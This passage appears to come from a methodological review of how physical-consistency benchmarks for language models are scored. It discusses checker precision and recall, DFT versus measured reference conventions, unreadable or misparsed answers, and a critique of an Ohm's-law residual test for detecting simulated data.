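| 100% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.57 |
| 77.2% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.36 |

The measured rate is too low when the checker's recall is higher than its precision, and too high when recall is lower. Kurban and colleagues conclude that PCR does not overstate consistency, but they say this holds only if the checker catches all real violations, as it did planted ones. Measuring recall on real violations would require reviewing answers that passed, which they did not do. If one in five of those answers contained a real violation, the checker would have missed 10 violations per 100 answers. These would almost cancel the 11.4 false alarms, and the true rate would be 0.51.

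A correction worked out for one model may not suit another. If the diffraction checker flagged 18.6% of every model's clean answers, a perfect model would score 0.814, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.820. Chance could explain the difference, because Sol's score comes from only 61 answers. A more likely reason is that most of the false alarms were near misses, and a model that reads plots more precisely produces fewer of them. The audit would have to be repeated for each model, or at least for each group of models with similar ability.

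### A correction that halved a result

The original spectra checker looked for the highest signal near the position a model had stated, without requiring a peak there. In a noisy spectrum with a sloping background, the signal can be high where there is no peak. In a first review, the checker's precision was 72.8%. The researchers replaced it with one that accepts only a clear local maximum, and precision rose to 92.7%. Of the 36 remaining false alarms, 34 were again near misses, with a real peak within 10 cm⁻¹ of the stated position but outside the 5 cm⁻¹ tolerance.

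This correction cut the average disagreement between accuracy and physical consistency from 41.8% to 22.2%, so almost half of the original disagreement came from a badly chosen rule. The old checker had passed many wrong answers, which made it look as if models often gave answers that were wrong but physically consistent. Spectra were only one of the three types in that average. If the other two barely changed, disagreement on spectra must have fallen by about 59 percentage points, from over 60%.

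Low precision led the researchers to this fault, but precision does not measure it. A checker that passes too many wrong answers has low recall, and a review of only the flagged answers leaves out the violations it missed.

### Correct answers under a different convention

Some false alarms occur because the model and the benchmark use different definitions of the same quantity. In their grounded-verification study, Polat and colleagues compared models' band gaps with the DFT values in the Materials Project, which are often 1 to 2 eV below the measured ones. Silicon's measured gap is 1.12 eV, for example, but the usual DFT calculations give about 0.6 eV. A model's correct answer of 1.12 eV would therefore be almost 90% higher than the database value.

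The checker flagged 116 band-gap answers as errors, but 107 of them (92%) were correct measured values. When the researchers accepted either the calculated or the measured value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. They don't explain how the other nine flags disappeared. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because the study lists only 175 readable band-gap answers in its main test, and 34.6% of 175 is about 61, not 116. The exact error rate is uncertain, but a large majority of the flags were clearly false alarms.

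Accepting two values makes a test more lenient, which alone could explain the fall in errors. For formation energies, by comparison, calculated and measured values differ by only 0.11 eV per atom on average, and accepting either one lowered the error rate only slightly, from 33.7% to 31.3%.

Reviewing flagged answers may not catch errors that come from the reference values themselves. The MatPCR review checked whether an answer violated the stated constraint, which for metallicity is agreement with a calculated band gap. Germanium is a semiconductor with a measured gap of about 0.7 eV, but the usual calculations give it little or no gap. A checker that relied on those calculations would flag the correct answer "not metallic", and a reviewer who used the same database would confirm the flag. MatPCR avoids some borderline cases by skipping materials with calculated gaps between 0.05 and 0.20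 eV, which excluded 125 of 3,000 materials in a test. This does not prevent errors for materials whose calculated gap is close to zero but whose real gap is larger.

Polat and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the conditions before grading and accept either documented convention where the two differ. This problem also arose with the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which appears in the formula for the entropy of an ideal gas. Its value is −1.1517 at a standard pressure of 100 kilopascals and −1.1649 at one atmosphere. The models gave the first value, but the checker used the outdated second value as its reference. Because the system asked models to revise flagged answers, this led Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one in five cases. Correcting the reference value eliminated all five errors.

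Stating the convention in the question is the safer remedy when answers to different questions must be consistent. Suppose one material has a measured band gap of 2.0 eV and a calculated gap of 1.0 eV, while another has gaps of 1.8 and 0.9 eV. A model that answers 1.0 for the first and 1.8 for the second passes both checks. But it ranks the materials in the wrong order, since the first has the larger gap under either convention. A test of consistency across questions should accept either convention but require the model to use the same one throughout. For crystals, the question also needs to specify the unit cell. Doing so would probably have prevented many of the apparent errors on lead sulfide.

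### Unreadable and misread answers

A benchmark that drops parse failures can make an unreliable model look good. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers | 100 | 40 |
| Readable answers that pass | 80 | 36 |
| Score with unreadable answers excluded | 80% | 90% |
| Score with unreadable answers counted as failures | 80% | 36% |
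| Possible score if a person read every answer | 80% | 36% to 96% |

Model B wins if the benchmark excludes its 60 unreadable answers, as *SCALAR* did with Grok's, but loses badly if the benchmark counts them as failures. Neither score measures how many of Model B's answers are correct, because some of the 60 may be right.

The grounded-verification study contains a real case with a similar spread in error rates, depending on how unreadable answers are counted. The researchers gave the models the correct molecular formulas and then asked questions about the compounds. Among the answers that the program could read, the error rate was 0.3%. But the program could not extract a formula from 42% of the answers, and counting these as errors raised the rate to 43%. The right formula did appear somewhere in 65% of the unreadable answers, often in a sentence that the program could not connect to the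 compound. Counting those as correct would give an error rate of about 16%.

Misreading a number is worse than failing to read it, because the scoring program then records an error the model did not make. In a test on physical constants, about 23 of 29 apparent errors came from the scoring program. A model would correctly write the charge of an electron as 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the program would drop the exponent. Scientific notation caused similar trouble in Atta-Duncan's reworded arithmetic problems.

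The fault also made correction look more effective than it was. When the system flagged one of these constants and asked again, the model often restated the same value in a form the program could read, so accuracy appeared to rise from 84% to 99%. After Polat and colleagues repaired the program, accuracy was 95.0% before correction and 95.7% after, with no significant difference. They also found that about a quarter of the answers from one prompting method used a typographic minus sign instead of a hyphen, which the program misread. Formation energies are often negative, so this inflated the method's error rate.

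These cases suggest that researchers who compare answers before and after feedback should check whether the proportion of readable answers changed. Polat and colleagues did this for molecular formulas, where the program could not read subscript characters. This problem eliminated 23.8% of answers before correction and 24.1% after, so better formatting cannot explain the improvement they reported there.

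### Data that fit Ohm's law too well

Separately measured quantities rarely satisfy an equation exactly, because real measurements contain noise. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) used this idea in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* to look for signs of artificial data. They asked GPT-5.2 to write programs that simulate a short circuit and record its voltage, current, resistance and power. One prompt gave only basic settings, and another described a real experiment in detail. They compared the simulated data with measurements from that experiment.

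Ohm's law says that resistance equals voltage divided by current, so they calculated

residual = recorded resistance − voltage / current

The typical residual was 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the simulated data and 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms in the measurements. Kimuya and colleagues call the simulated figure physically impossible. They argue that independent noise in the voltage and current would have produced larger residuals, so the program must have calculated one from the other.

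The residual doesn't support that conclusion, because the programs calculated the resistance by dividing voltage by current. Suppose a program generates 2.53 volts and 49.2 amperes with independent noise. It records a resistance of 2.53 / 49.2, and the test then subtracts 2.53 / 49.2. The result is zero apart from the computer's rounding, whatever the two numbers are. According to the paper, the program written from the basic prompt did add independent noise to the voltage and current before dividing.

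The measurements contain the same kind of perfect agreement. Recorded power matches voltage times current to within 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, presumably because someone calculated it from the voltage and current. By the argument applied to the simulated resistance, the real experiment would also be impossible. The larger resistance residual in the measurements may come from averaging, since each recorded value combines 10,000 readings. For example, readings of 0.8 volts at 10 amperes and 1.0 volt at 8 amperes have an average resistance of 0.1025 ohms, but dividing the average voltage by the average current gives 0.1 ohms.

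A valid version of the test would need a resistance measured separately, for example with an ohmmeter. Researchers could also check how much voltage divided by current varies over time. If a program calculated the voltage from the current and a fixed resistance, the ratio would be constant. Independent noise of 2% in both the voltage and the current would make it vary by about 2.8%.

Kimuya and colleagues make a similar mistake about the data from the detailed prompt, in which voltage tended to fall as current rose. They call this impossible for a resistor. That is true if the resistance is fixed, but the simulated short circuit had a varying resistance and a power supply with internal resistance, so when the short circuit's resistance rises, the current falls and the voltage across it rises.

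The simulated data were still badly wrong. The experiment measured 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes, or 7.7 watts. The basic prompt led to about 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, or 125 watts. With the detailed prompt, the simulated values averaged 0.054 volts and 4.9 amperes, which implies about 0.26 watts. Comparing the simulated values with the measured ones reveals both errors without a consistency test.
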